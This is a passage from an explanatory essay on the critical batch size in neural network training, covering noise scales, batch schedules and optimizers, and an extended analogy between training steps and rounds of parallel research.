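| 4,096 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |

The number of steps fell with every increase in the number of prompts per step. Between 128 and 1,024 prompts, each doubling halved the steps and used no extra answers. The next doubling, to 2,048, saved three steps but used 60% more answers. On this fixed hardware, the run with 4,096 prompts took six steps but 14 hours, because each step involved much more work.

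By Li and colleagues' definition, these figures put the critical batch size at 2,048 prompts, because that batch size needed twelve steps, twice the minimum of six. But that minimum is only the fewest steps in the test. If a batch of 8,192 had needed three steps, the critical batch size would have come out higher.

The smooth formula doesn't fit the table very well. With a critical batch size of 2,048 prompts, it predicts that the run at 1,024 would use about 40% more answers than the run at 128, but the two used the same number. The measurements are coarse, though, because Li and colleagues tested the model only at intervals. The run with 2,048 prompts was already scoring 79.6% at its recorded finish, so it had probably passed 77% earlier.

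Gradient lengths from the same runs give a rough check on the noise explanation. When noise dominates, doubling the batch should shrink the typical gradient to 71% of its length, but between 2,048 and 4,096 prompts it shrank only to 82%. Under the 2018 relation between batch size and gradient length, that implies a simplified noise scale of about 3,700 prompts, less than twice the critical batch size. Li and colleagues also tested PPO, an algorithm that trains a second model to estimate how well an answer will score. For PPO, the same calculation gives a noise scale of about 1,200 answers, although learning per answer did not decline until the batch size reached at least 2,048. The noise scale had the right order of magnitude in both cases, but an engineer relying on the PPO figure would have stopped increasing the batch size too early.

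Tuning the learning rate mattered in these runs too. When Li and colleagues doubled the batch from 128 to 256 prompts, the model needed 100 steps to reach the target with the learning rate unchanged, but 60 when they raised it.

### The curve is more reliable than the forecast

Aach and colleagues found some sign in their 433 training runs that the noise scale errs in a consistent direction for each kind of task, which would let engineers correct for it. It tended to overestimate the critical batch size for image classifiers and to underestimate it for language models and image generators, whichever of the common definitions the researchers used. The classifiers and autoencoders from 2018 follow the same pattern.

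The size of the error is harder to determine. The 2018 language model had a noise scale 1.5 times its critical batch size, while the OLMo models had noise scales orders of magnitude smaller than their critical batch sizes. The two studies used different networks, very different amounts of training data, and different definitions of the critical batch size. The largest batch that Aach and colleagues tried on language models was about 2 million tokens, so their runs could not have detected a limit of 17 million. Changing the learning rate shifted the 2018 measurements, and it also changed theirs by nearly a factor of ten.

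The critical batch size also depends on the measure of success. *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) fits the 2018 curve to training runs of networks that learn from records of user actions. For the same network and data, the critical batch size was about 570 when the goal was a certain loss, and about a third of that when the goal was a ranking score that gives most weight to the top of the list.

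The shape of the formula's curve has held up better, except at very small batches. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that the combinations of batch size and step count that reach a given loss lie on a single curve with a minimum number of steps. Unlike the 2018 curve, this one also has a minimum batch size, below which training never reaches the target loss, much as Zhou and colleagues found at a constant learning rate.

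Large batches matter most for the comparison with research, and the evidence consistently shows that making batches larger eventually stops reducing the number of training steps needed. The batch size at which this happens is much harder to predict, even for a neural network whose gradients an engineer can measure at any moment.

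## What raises or lowers the critical batch size

The critical batch size is hard to predict partly because it changes. It rises during a training run, depends on the target loss, and can be several times larger with a different optimizer.

### Later in training, larger batches help more

Early in training, nearly every example pushes the model's parameters in a similar direction. An untrained language model first has to learn that some words are common, and almost any sentence provides evidence of this. Once the model has learned such simple patterns, the true gradient is smaller, but the gradients of individual examples still vary about as much as before. The noise scale is this variance divided by the squared length of the true gradient, so it rises.

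In the earlier one-parameter example, a slope of 1 gave a noise scale of 100. The slope of a bowl-shaped loss is proportional to the distance from the bottom, so halfway to the bottom the slope falls to 1/2 and the noise scale rises to 400. When only a tenth of the distance remains, the noise scale is 10,000.

That calculation holds the gradient noise fixed, but in language models the noise may also grow during training. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) measures this noise at randomly shifted copies of an untrained network and finds more of it farther from the starting point. This is only indirect evidence, because random shifts are not training. Greater noise would raise the useful batch size, as a shorter gradient does.

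In the runs that Aach and colleagues recorded, the noise scale increased as training went on, and for language models it ended at roughly half a million to a million tokens. Runs whose batch sizes differed by a factor of up to 16 followed nearly the same curve, provided each had a well-chosen learning rate. So the rise depends on how far training has progressed rather than on the batch size.

### Batch schedules in published language models

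Developers of large language models have acted on this for years by starting with a small batch and enlarging it during training. *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (Li, Bu and Xu, 2026) collects many of the published schedules, and *LIBRA* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) lists MiniMax-01's.

| Model | Tokens per step | When the batch grew |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 32,000 to 3.2 million | steadily, early in the run |
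| PaLM (Google) | 1 million, 2.1 million, 4.2 million | after 50,000 and 115,000 of 255,000 steps |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 1.5 million, 3 million | halfway |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | 4 million, 8 million, 16 million | the last time after 2.87 trillion tokens |
| MiniMax-01 (MiniMax) | 16, 32, 64, 128 million | in three doublings |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 67 million | never |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | a small batch, rising to 94.4 million | not disclosed |

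These schedules reflect what engineers believed about the critical batch size, but they are only weak evidence of its actual value. Li, Bu and Xu describe most of them as step functions chosen by rule of thumb. Kimi K2 was trained with a constant batch size and is still a strong model, perhaps because the early phase, when a large batch wastes the most samples, is a small part of a run of more than 15 trillion tokens.

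Controlled comparisons are more informative. Lyu and colleagues trained LLaMA-2 13B, a 13-billion-parameter language model, to the same loss twice on 64 chips. Training with a constant batch took 51 billion tokens. Growing the batch from 32 to 128 to 512 sequences took 34 billion, a third less. But training time fell only from 127 hours to 114, because small batches did not keep the chips fully busy. Zhou and colleagues automate the schedule by enlarging the batch at regular intervals, each time by slightly more than the increase their fitted formula recommends. They report better models in several settings.

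There is also a reason to enlarge the batch that has nothing to do with a rising noise scale. Li, Bu and Xu treat the noise scale as constant throughout training and still find that the batch should usually grow. Later steps have fewer steps after them to correct their errors, so noise does more damage near the end. If the learning rate never falls, their formula for the best batch size after t of T steps is

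B(t) = ½ × B_average × √(T / (T − t))

This schedule starts at half the average batch size, reaches the average three quarters of the way through, and is five times the average with 1% of the run left. If the learning rate instead falls linearly to zero, the shrinking steps suppress the late noise, and the best batch size is constant. In tests, schedules of this kind improved compute efficiency by 6% to 15%. A growing batch size in a published schedule therefore doesn't prove that the critical batch size grew by the same factor.

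A bigger batch is not a full substitute for a smaller learning rate, although both reduce the effect of noise. Li, Bu and Xu ran nine pairs of training runs, with the ratio of learning rate to batch size following the same schedule in both runs of a pair. They lowered the learning rate in one run and enlarged the batch in the other. The run with the lowered learning rate had the lower loss in all nine pairs, by 0.017 to 0.743.

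### More data matters more than a bigger network

Larger models generally train with larger batches, but developers usually also give them more data, so the effects of model size and data on the critical batch size are easy to confuse. Zhang and colleagues separated these effects by training language models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using their 20% overhead definition of the critical batch size.

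When data grew in proportion to the model, the critical batch size grew roughly as the square root of the model's size:

B_crit ≈ 93.2 × N^0.47

Here N is the number of parameters in millions and the batch is in sequences of 512 tokens. When every model instead received the same amount of data, they got

B_crit ≈ 621 × N^0.087

Going from 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters raises the first figure about 3.5 times, from roughly 750 sequences to 2,600, but raises the second by only about a quarter. Zhang and colleagues then held one model at 302 million parameters and varied the data from about a quarter of the standard amount to four times as much. The critical batch size rose with the data much as it had when both grew. Making the network deeper instead of wider made no visible difference.

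This fits with the effect of the stage of training. More data lets a model reach a lower loss, where the gradient is weaker relative to its noise. Aach and colleagues found a similar result by measuring gradients. At the same training loss, the noise scale was roughly the same for small and large networks, and large networks had higher values mainly because they reached lower losses. They scaled the starting parameters and learning rates with width to keep training comparable across sizes, so the agreement might be worse without this scaling. Neither study tested models much larger than a billion parameters, and the models in the table of schedules are far larger.

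Zhang and colleagues also give theoretical reasons for both halves of the finding. As a network gets very wide, its training approaches a fixed limiting behaviour, so adding more width eventually stops changing the critical batch size. They analyse a simple regression problem and find that when noise is the main source of error, the critical batch size grows as the amount of data raised to a power between 0 and 1/2.

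Because the exponent is below 1, training on more data takes more steps even at the critical batch size. If the data grows tenfold, the critical batch size grows by a factor of 10^0.47, or about three, so training takes more than three times as many steps. More ambitious goals allow more parallel work, but they also require more successive steps.

### Steep directions and shallow ones

The optimizer matters because the landscape is much steeper in some directions than in others. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* works this out in the noisy quadratic model. Its loss is a bowl with 10,000 independent directions. The steepest has curvature 1, the next 1/2, then 1/3, and so on down to 1/10,000. In a direction with curvature h and noise variance c, plain gradient descent with learning rate ε has this expected loss after t steps:

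loss(t) = (1 − εh)^(2t) × loss(0) + [1 − (1 − εh)^(2t)] × εc / (2B(2 − εh))

The term with loss(0) is the remaining initial error, which shrinks with every step. The term with B rises towards the noise floor described earlier. A higher learning rate makes the initial error shrink faster but raises the floor.

With small batches, the noise floor limits training speed. Reaching a low loss requires a low learning rate, and doubling the batch allows a learning rate about twice as high, which halves the number of steps. With large batches, the noise floor hardly matters and curvature is the main limit. A learning rate above 2 makes the parameters overshoot by more and more in the steepest direction. At a learning rate of 1, each step removes one ten-thousandth of the remaining distance in the shallowest direction, so halving that distance takes about 7,000 steps at any batch size. The critical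 batch size is where the main limit changes from noise to curvature.

Preconditioning eases the curvature limit by rescaling the gradient to take relatively longer steps in shallow directions. If it divides each direction by the square root of its curvature, the steepest and shallowest directions differ by a factor of 100 instead of 10,000, and halving the distance in the shallowest one takes about 70 steps. The longer steps also magnify noise, and at the same learning rate the floor in the shallowest direction is 100 times higher. A larger batch can reduce this noise, which is why preconditioning raises the critical batch size.

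A better optimizer has much less room to reduce the number of samples than the number of steps. In this model, no method can get the expected loss below the number of directions divided by twice the number of samples. A target of 0.01 with 10,000 directions therefore requires at least 500,000 samples. Since the critical batch size is the minimum number of samples divided by the minimum number of steps, an optimizer that mainly cuts steps raises it.

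Suppose a better optimizer cuts the minimum steps of the hypothetical run from 10,000 to 2,500. The critical batch size then rises from 1,000 to 4,000. The better optimizer makes little difference until the batch is large. At a batch size of 100, it speeds up training by 7%, from 110,000 steps to 102,500. At a batch size of 10,000, it cuts training from 11,000 steps to 3,500.

In the model, momentum raises the critical batch size. With small batches it amounts to a higher learning rate, which the engineer could have chosen anyway, but with large batches it saves many steps. Averaging the parameters over recent steps reduces the critical batch size, because it lowers the noise floor, which helps small batches but does nothing for large ones.

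The researchers checked these predictions on five kinds of network, tuning each optimizer separately at each batch size. K-FAC, which approximates the curvature in some detail, had the largest critical batch size every time. Adam, whose rescaling is cruder, generally came next, ahead of gradient descent with momentum. The order was clearest for a small language model. For one image classifier, the gaps were much smaller when the researchers measured error on the training data instead of on new images, so faster optimization may not explain all of the advantage there.

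### Newer optimizers

AdamW was the standard optimizer for language models for years. Muon, a more recent optimizer, treats a layer's parameters as a matrix and adjusts each update to be about equally strong in all the matrix's main directions. This adjustment works somewhat like preconditioning, so based on the noisy quadratic model, we would expect Muon to tolerate larger batches.

Experiments mostly agree that Muon handles large batches at least as well as AdamW. Essential AI's *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) compares the two at 13 batch sizes, from 128,000 to 16 million tokens. AdamW always needed more tokens than Muon to reach a given loss, and the ratio did not shrink as the batch grew. Essential AI points out that critical batch size alone could not have revealed this, because two optimizers can start losing efficiency at different batch sizes and then lose it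 at different rates. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) defines the critical batch size as the one that uses the fewest samples, and finds that Muon's is equal to or larger than AdamW's.

The largest tests come from NVIDIA. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) report in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* that Muon and SOAP, another preconditioning method, kept their efficiency at batches of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. In a 72-billion-parameter model, Muon with a final batch of 50 million tokens reached a lower loss than AdamW with 25 million. Muon's batch grew from 2 million tokens during the run while AdamW's stayed fixed, so the schedule may explain some of the difference. The Muon model scored higher than the AdamW model on coding tests and lower on mathematics.

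Khona and colleagues used mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, and this also affects the critical batch size. If each token uses 8 of 256 experts, a batch of 25 million tokens gives the average expert only about 780,000. The experts therefore train on small, noisy batches, while the shared parts of the network train on the whole batch and reach the limit first. Tao and colleagues tried giving the experts lower learning rates than the shared parts because of their smaller batches, but it did not help.

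Preconditioning does not always help, however. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) compares five optimizers, each tuned separately at four batch sizes and always trained on 1.7 billion tokens. SOAP had the lowest loss at batches from 128,000 to 1 million tokens. At 2 million tokens, Shampoo, an older, related optimizer, had the lowest loss and SOAP came third.

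They also proved that such reversals can happen even with perfect tuning. Their example has one steep direction with no noise and one shallow direction with a lot of noise. Newton's method divides the gradient in each direction by its full curvature, which magnifies the noise in the shallow direction. Plain gradient descent does better than Newton's method when the batch is a single sample, but worse when the whole budget goes into one step. The 2019 researchers found a small benefit from preconditioning even at tiny batches, but they assumed that noise is proportional to curvature, so shallow directions have little noise. Which result applies to a real network depends on which of its directions are noisy.

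A further experiment suggests that much of the extra loss from a large batch comes from very few directions. Dang and colleagues took a partly trained language model and raised the batch sixteenfold, to 2 million tokens, which left the loss higher than continuing with small batches would have. They then repeated the experiment but kept small-batch updates in the 768 steepest of about 85 million directions. This removed between 35% and 59.5% of the extra loss for most of the run, while keeping them in 768 random directions removed at most 3%. The effect disappeared near the end, when the learning rate was falling. The steepest directions seem to need frequent small corrections, which one long step with a large batch cannot provide.

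### Signal, noise and the use of a clean direction

All these influences work through the strength of the signal, the amount of noise, and how much progress one step can make when its direction is exactly right. The results below come from changing each of these in the hypothetical run while holding the other two fixed.

| Change | Minimum steps | Minimum samples | Critical batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
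| None | 10,000 | 10 million | 1,000 |
| True gradient half as long throughout | 10,000 | 40 million | 4,000 |
| Noise variance halved | 10,000 | 5 million | 500 |
| Optimizer needs a quarter of the steps | 2,500 | 10 million | 4,000 |

A high critical batch size is therefore not good in itself. In this example, a fainter signal and a better optimizer both raise it to 4,000, but the fainter signal quadruples the samples the run needs, while the better optimizer cuts the steps. Reducing the noise lowers the critical batch size and also reduces the compute needed for training at every batch size. If the analogy with research holds, better research methods correspond to the better optimizer and would make large numbers of parallel researchers more useful.

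## Research described as noisy optimization, term by term

Better research methods can be compared to a better optimizer only if the rest of the theory also has counterparts in research. Some writers have already made parts of this comparison. The closest is Mabrok's *The Local Minimum Trap* (2026), which describes science as gradient descent across a landscape of possible frameworks for understanding nature. The height of each point is that framework's "explanatory cost", which rises as the framework leaves more things unexplained, makes predictions harder to derive or obscures more of what is going on. At each step, the scientific community moves in the direction that lowers this cost fastest.

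Mabrok argues that science gets stuck where no small change helps, even though a better framework exists far away. The equation includes neither noise nor the number of researchers. Taken literally, it implies that a second researcher would add nothing, because the community already knows the exact slope. *Critical Parameters for Scalable Distributed Learning with Large Batches and Asynchronous Updates* (2021) gives the same limit for training, where the critical batch size is 1 without noise.

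Trammell describes research as proceeding in rounds, with a limit on how much adding people can speed it up. In one example, a robot factory cannot double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers join, because they have to find improvements, put them in place and test them, probably several times over. This limit depends on the tools for dividing up and coordinating work, whereas the critical batch size depends on how noisy each result is. No published source seems to match batch size with the number of parallel researchers, so the mapping here starts from the definitions of the training terms.

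### Matching the terms

| Training | Research | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The shared baseline, meaning the method or recipe that everyone currently starts from | Well, if the field has one |
| Loss | Distance from a goal | Well, if somebody can measure it |
| Gradient | The direction of useful change to the baseline | Partly |
| Sample | One noisy experiment | Well |
| Batch size | Number of experiments in a round | Well |
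| Step | One round | Well |
| Noise scale | Variance of one experiment's result, divided by the squared true effect | Well, for a single change |
| Learning rate | How far the field moves its baseline on given evidence | Poorly |
| Curvature | How quickly the gain from a change fades as the field pushes it further | Poorly |

The analogy fits best for projects like autoresearch, a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an AI agent repeatedly edits code to improve it. When the team behind SkyPilot, software for running AI jobs on many machines, gave the agent 16 chips, each experiment ran for about five minutes and produced a single score. The code corresponds to the baseline and the score to the loss. Historians and particle physicists share a great deal of knowledge within their fields, but neither field has a single recipe that everyone edits or a single score.

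The goal has to be a number that researchers fix in advance. Li and colleagues define the critical batch size only for a "declared learning target", and the size can change with the target. A mathematician looking for a proof may have no useful measure of distance until the proof is finished, and so no slope to estimate along the way.

The gradient is a weaker match because an experiment usually yields much less information than a training sample. A training algorithm calculates the slope for every parameter from one sample, while an experiment usually yields one score for one change. If a thousand laboratories each test a different change, each change has a sample size of one, and the laboratories are dividing up tasks more than averaging results.

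Varying many things at once would avoid part of this problem. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) describes natural selection this way. Individuals differ in many traits, and a statistical fit (regression) of reproductive success against all the traits together gives a slope for each trait. When the individuals are all very similar, these slopes approach the ordinary gradient. Similarly, laboratories that each made a random set of small changes could learn about every change from every run, although the effects of the other changes would add to the noise.

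In training, averaging enough samples gives the true gradient, because the data define it, but averaging many experiments can still give the wrong answer. For example, a thousand tests on small models could all show gains from a change that makes a large model worse.

### Step size and curvature

The learning rate in the formula corresponds to a field's boldness, meaning how much the field changes its baseline when the evidence has a given strength. An engineer chooses the learning rate, but nobody chooses a field's boldness, which depends on habits, editors and how hard it is to switch. Mabrok defines science's learning rate as how quickly the community can absorb small changes, which is closer to the duration of a round than to the length of a step. The formula also applies only if the field is bolder when it has more evidence.

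Curvature determines how large a step the field should take. In research, it would include both the diminishing returns to any one change and the interactions between changes, since two improvements that each work alone may conflict. Researchers mostly discover both by going too far. Mabrok expects strong interactions because choosing one tool restricts the choice of others. Adopting calculus, for example, favours continuous models over discrete ones. If such interactions make the landscape rugged, the quadratic approximation behind the batch-size formula holds only for very small steps.

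Frank's framework suggests that variation can partly substitute for inverse curvature. In natural selection, the spread of a trait across the population plays the role that inverse curvature plays in Newton's method. A population changes most in traits that vary a lot and cannot change in a trait that is the same in every individual. Similarly, a field cannot improve an assumption that nobody varies, however many experiments it runs. Frank distinguishes this shared mathematical form from an empirical hypothesis, so we can't infer from it how large a step real fields take.

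### The conditions for an exact match

The formula for training steps carries over to research exactly if a field tunes its boldness and meets five further conditions:

1. The experiments in a round all estimate the same quantity, which is the effect of one change to one baseline, and they are right on average.
2. Their errors are independent.
3. Researchers average the results. Keeping the best result follows different mathematics.
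4. Everyone updates together, so that each round starts from a baseline that all the researchers share.
5. Every round takes the same amount of time.

The first three conditions make the variance of the pooled estimate inversely proportional to the number of experiments. The fourth makes it possible to count rounds. Karpathy's plans for autoresearch would violate it, since he wants agents to be "asynchronously massively collaborative", like a community of researchers instead of a single doctoral student (Fortune, 2026). The fifth makes it possible to convert rounds into months.

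### A case that meets them

Suppose some laboratories share a recipe for training a language model and want to raise the model's test score by 5 points. They adjust one ingredient per round, and they cannot tell which ingredient to adjust next until they have settled the current one. (Real problems may or may not force researchers to wait like this.) They already know the baseline's score precisely from many earlier runs.

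The first ingredient is the share of computer code in the training data. One more percentage point of code improves the score by 0.1 points, and the noise in a single run has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The noise is five times as large as the effect, so the noise scale is 5², or 25 runs. Because only one ingredient changes, the curvature cancels out, as in the earlier one-parameter example.

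Each further percentage point of code helps slightly less than the one before. The best choice is ten extra points, which raises the score by 0.5. If every later ingredient behaves in the same way, laboratories with perfect information need ten rounds to gain their 5 points, so S_min = 10. The minimum number of runs, E_min, is 25 × 10 = 250, and the number of rounds is

S = 10 + 250/B

where B is the number of runs per round.

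| Runs per round | Average gain per round (points) | Rounds | Total runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 260 | 260 |
| 25 | 0.25 | 20 | 500 |
| 100 | 0.40 | 12.5 | 1,250 |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 10.25 | 10,250 |

The fractions are averages. If a round takes a month, 100 runs per round reach the goal in about a year, and 1,000 runs per round reach it a little over two months sooner.

With 25 runs, the laboratories should add only half as much code as their average result suggests, or about five percentage points instead of ten. Adding exactly five would gain 0.375 points, but their estimate is noisy, so they sometimes add far too much or too little, which reduces the average gain to 0.25 points.

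In the same example, if the laboratories make 1,000 runs per round but respond to the results as cautiously as they should respond to a single run, they need about 133 rounds instead of 10.25. A field that changes its practice slowly however strong the evidence would therefore seem to have too many researchers, even if a bolder field could use them all.

Often a field can only adopt a change or reject it. Suppose each proposed change is equally likely to raise or lower the score by 0.1 points, and the laboratories adopt it whenever the average of their runs is positive. One run per round then achieves 16% of the greatest possible progress, 25 runs achieve 68% and 100 runs achieve 95%, whereas the formula gives 4%, 50% and 80%. Progress under this rule still has a ceiling, but it at first grows with the square root of the number of runs, so returns diminish from the first researchers onward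 and the field gets close to the ceiling sooner.

Researchers can also change the noise scale by designing experiments differently. A trial with five extra percentage points of code raises the score by 0.375 points, nearly four times the effect of a one-point trial, with the same noise. The noise scale drops from 25 runs to fewer than two, and one run per round would reach the goal in about 28 rounds instead of 260. But too large a change can hide the effect, since adding twenty points of code leaves the score unchanged. An engineer training a network has no equivalent choice, because the algorithm calculates each sample's slope directly.

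Well-designed experiments with large, clear effects leave less for other researchers to do in the same round. OpenAI described the same effect in neural network training, where processing more examples at once soon adds little if the noise scale is small.

### How this differs from a significance test

McCandlish and colleagues point out that ordinary methods for choosing a sample size already use the noise scale implicitly, since the number of measurements needed to detect an effect grows with the variance divided by the squared effect. To meet the usual standard of an 80% chance of detecting the 0.1-point improvement at the 5% significance level, the laboratories would need about 196 runs, almost eight times the noise scale.

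With 196 runs per round, the laboratories would finish in about 11 rounds and use around 2,200 runs, compared with 20 rounds and 500 runs at the critical batch size. The higher standard makes sense if a mistake is hard to undo. Here mistakes do little harm, because the laboratories move only part of the way each time and most rounds make up for the occasional bad one. A field that demands a significant result before every small change to its baseline may be working well past its critical batch size without its researchers realizing it.

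### When rounds get longer

The time it takes to pool results can grow with the number of people involved. In *Optimal Mini-Batch Size Selection for Fast Gradient Descent*, Perrone, Kyrillidis and colleagues (2019) separate training time into the number of updates and the time per update, which includes communication between machines. With an efficient network protocol, communication time stays roughly constant as machines are added. When all machines communicate through one central server, it grows in proportion to their number.

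A research group with one coordinator resembles the central server. Suppose the runs in each round take a week, and the coordinator then spends a hundredth of a working week, about 24 minutes, on each run's results. The project takes 25 weeks at 25 runs per round and 22.5 weeks, the minimum, at 50. At 1,000 it takes 113 weeks, because reading the results takes ten times as long as producing them. The number of rounds still falls as the formula predicts, but past 50 runs per round the extra reading takes more time than the fewer rounds save. Adding researchers then delays the result, whereas with equal round times it would at worst make no difference.

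### A ceiling without a neural network

The example's equation has the general form

S = S_min + E_min/B

with a fixed part and a part that people can share. Perrone and colleagues found this relationship by measuring how many updates networks needed at different batch sizes, on image recognition and translation tasks. It fitted their data well, though not perfectly: for one image classifier that used the Adam optimizer, the fitted fixed part was negative, which cannot be a real number of updates.

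Computer scientists call this form Amdahl's law, after an argument in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (Amdahl, 1967). If a fraction f of a job must run serially and the rest divides perfectly among P processors, the time falls from T to fT + (1 − f)T/P. The job can therefore never run more than 1/f times as fast as it would on one processor, however many are added.

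With one run per round, the research example takes 260 rounds. Ten of those are serial, so the serial fraction f is 1/26 and the greatest possible speedup is 26. The critical batch size is the ratio of divisible to serial work, 250 to 10, or 25. At 25 runs per round, the laboratories work 13 times as fast as with one, which is half the maximum speedup. Any project has a ceiling of this kind if some of its work must happen in order and the rest can be divided evenly among people.

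*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies Amdahl's law to scientific progress, with AI as the source of the speedup. If AI makes 40% of the work 90 times faster, the whole job is only about 65% faster, because the other 60% takes as long as before. That 60% includes any work AI cannot speed up, such as building a factory to test an idea, whether or not that work has to happen in sequence.

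This form is so common that finding it in data on research would reveal little about the cause. The alignment researchers in the earlier example, who each work alone until one has a lucky success, follow the same curve without averaging anything. Training theory explains the divisible part as noise and provides a way to estimate that part's size from the variance of single experiments. The neural-network comparison can contribute these two things beyond Amdahl's law, but they apply only as far as the five conditions hold.

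The maximum speedup under Amdahl's law can also change when the job changes. *Parallel algorithms in linear algebra* (2010) gives the example of calculations on square tables of numbers. Doubling the length of each side can require eight times as much arithmetic, which processors can share, but only four times as much serial work to read the data in and out. The serial fraction shrinks, so the maximum speedup rises. A harder research goal makes room for more parallel researchers only if it increases the number of runs by a larger factor than the number of rounds. If the laboratories aim for 10 points instead of 5 with the same kinds of ingredient, they need at least 20 rounds and 500 runs, and the maximum speedup stays at 26. If the goal still takes 10 rounds but each run is twice as noisy, they need at least 1,000 runs, and the maximum speedup rises to 101.

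## Averaging results, keeping the best one and dividing up tasks

The formula for training steps applies to research only if researchers average their results, and often they have no reason to. A chemist who tests a thousand compounds wants the best one, not the average. Programmers who split up a large program need every part. How much each additional worker helps depends on how the results are combined.

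The table shows what different numbers of attempts achieve in a single round. The averaging column uses the 2018 formula with a noise scale of 100. The next two columns give the expected value of the best attempt, first when values follow the bell-shaped normal distribution and then when they follow a heavy-tailed one, in which rare attempts are worth far more than the rest. In the last column, each attempt completes one of 1,000 separate tasks.

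| Attempts | Averaging (share of maximum progress) | Best attempt, normal (standard deviations above average) | Best attempt, heavy-tailed (an average attempt is worth 2) | Dividing (tasks done) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 9% | 1.54 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 100 | 50% | 2.51 | 17.7 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 3.24 | 56 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 3.85 | 177 | 1,000 |

### The best of many attempts

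Arnold (2007), in *Foundations of Real-Valued Evolutionary Algorithms*, gives the formula behind the normal column. If attempts have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the expected best of n attempts is

n/√(2π) × ∫ z e^(−z²/2) Φ(z)^(n−1) dz

where Φ(z) is the chance that a single attempt falls below z. The formula weights each value z by the chance that one of the attempts lands there while the other n − 1 fall below it. For large n, the result grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of n.

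The gain from keeping the best result grows slowly, with diminishing returns from the start. Going from 10 attempts to 100 adds 0.97 standard deviations, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds 0.61. Doubling the gain from 10 attempts takes nearly 600 attempts. But the gain has no ceiling, so more attempts always help a field that keeps the best result, whereas they eventually add almost nothing in a field that averages.

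Extra attempts help much more when their value is heavy-tailed. In the table, every attempt is worth at least 1, and the chance that it is worth more than x is 1/x². The expected best of n attempts is then about 1.77 × √n, so making a hundred times as many attempts makes the expected best ten times as valuable. If the chance fell as 1/x³ instead, the expected best would grow with the cube root of n. The case for funding many parallel projects therefore depends on how common great successes are, which is hard to estimate because there are so few of them.

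### Picking a winner from noisy scores

Researchers rarely know the true value of an attempt. They see a score, which includes some error, and the attempt with the best score may just be a lucky one. Suppose the errors are also normally distributed, and call their standard deviation divided by that of the true values ϑ. Arnold shows that noise multiplies the expected gain from picking the winner by

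1 / √(1 + ϑ²)

If scoring errors are as large as the real differences between attempts, ϑ is 1 and the gain falls to 71% of what perfect scores would give. If the errors are five times as large as the differences, the top-scoring of 10,000 attempts is about 0.76 standard deviations better than average, a smaller gain than from picking the best of three attempts with perfect scores.

The winner's score also overstates how far its quality is above average, by a factor of 1 + ϑ². With ϑ equal to 1, the winner of 100 attempts scores 3.55 standard deviations above average, but its true quality is only 1.77 above. If a field publishes its winners' scores, many of them will shrink when somebody repeats the experiments.

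Researchers can reduce the errors by running each candidate several times and averaging the scores. Suppose a laboratory can do 1,000 runs, and the error in one run is five times the real spread between candidates.

| Candidates | Runs of each | Expected true gain from picking the winner (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.34 |
| 25 | 40 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.38 |

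The laboratory does best with roughly 25 to 30 candidates, and the worst of these plans is to try a thousand different ideas once each. So averaging is useful when experiments are noisy, even in a field where the goal is only to find the best ideas.

### Tasks that run out or get in each other's way

Two identical factories make twice as many cars as one, but Trammell points out that a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds almost nothing, because everyone can already use the first team's results. Twice as many researchers get twice as much done only if they do different things, which takes some coordination.

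Suppose 100 teams each pick one of 100 equally useful tasks without consulting one another. On average they cover only 63, because some teams pick the same task. With 200 teams they cover 87. When work is divided at random, the number of tasks covered therefore levels off as teams are added, much as the benefit of averaging does, although no results are being averaged.

Finished tasks also have to fit together. Suppose each change to a recipe raises its score by 0.1 points on its own, but interference between each pair of changes lowers the combined score by 0.002. Ten changes together then gain 0.91 points instead of 1.0, and fifty gain 2.55 instead of 5. A hundred gain only 0.1, the same as a single change. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of changes, so interference too small to notice between two changes can cancel nearly all the gains from a hundred.

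### Search by trial and score

Evolution strategies are search methods that test many random variations of a baseline in parallel, score them, and move the baseline toward the ones that scored well. They resemble research more closely than ordinary training does, because each trial gives only a score and no gradient. They can either average the good trials or keep only the best one, so the two rules can be compared on the same problem.

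Arnold describes a 1997 experiment by M. Herdy that used the keep-the-best method to match the taste of a coffee. In each round, experts tasted five random variations on the current blend and picked the closest to the target. After 11 rounds they could not tell the blend from the target, although its ingredients were very different from those the experts would have chosen.

To calculate how many trials are useful in one round of the averaging version, suppose the baseline has d adjustable ingredients. Each trial changes every ingredient by a random amount. Call the changes σz, where z is a list of d independent normal numbers with standard deviation 1, and σ sets their typical size. If the changes are small, the score shifts by σGᵀz, where G is the list of true slopes, as in training. Dividing this shift by σ and multiplying by z turns one score into an estimate of all d slopes:

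estimate = (Gᵀz) z

It is right on average, because products of different random numbers average to zero and the square of each averages to one. To find its variance, split z into a part u that points along the true gradient and parts in the d − 1 directions at right angles to it. Only u affects the score, so the estimate equals |G|u times z. Along the gradient, this is |G|u², which has a variance of 2|G|². In each of the other directions it averages zero and has a variance of |G|². The total variance is (d + 1)|G|², and dividing by |G|² gives the simplified noise scale:

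B_simple = d + 1

Scoring errors add noise in all d directions. With ϑ again standing for the size of the errors relative to the real differences between trials, the noise scale becomes

B_simple = d + 1 + dϑ²

A recipe with 100 ingredients has a noise scale of 101 trials even if the scores are perfect. The noise scale rises to 201 when scoring errors are as large as the real differences, and to 2,601 when they are five times as large.

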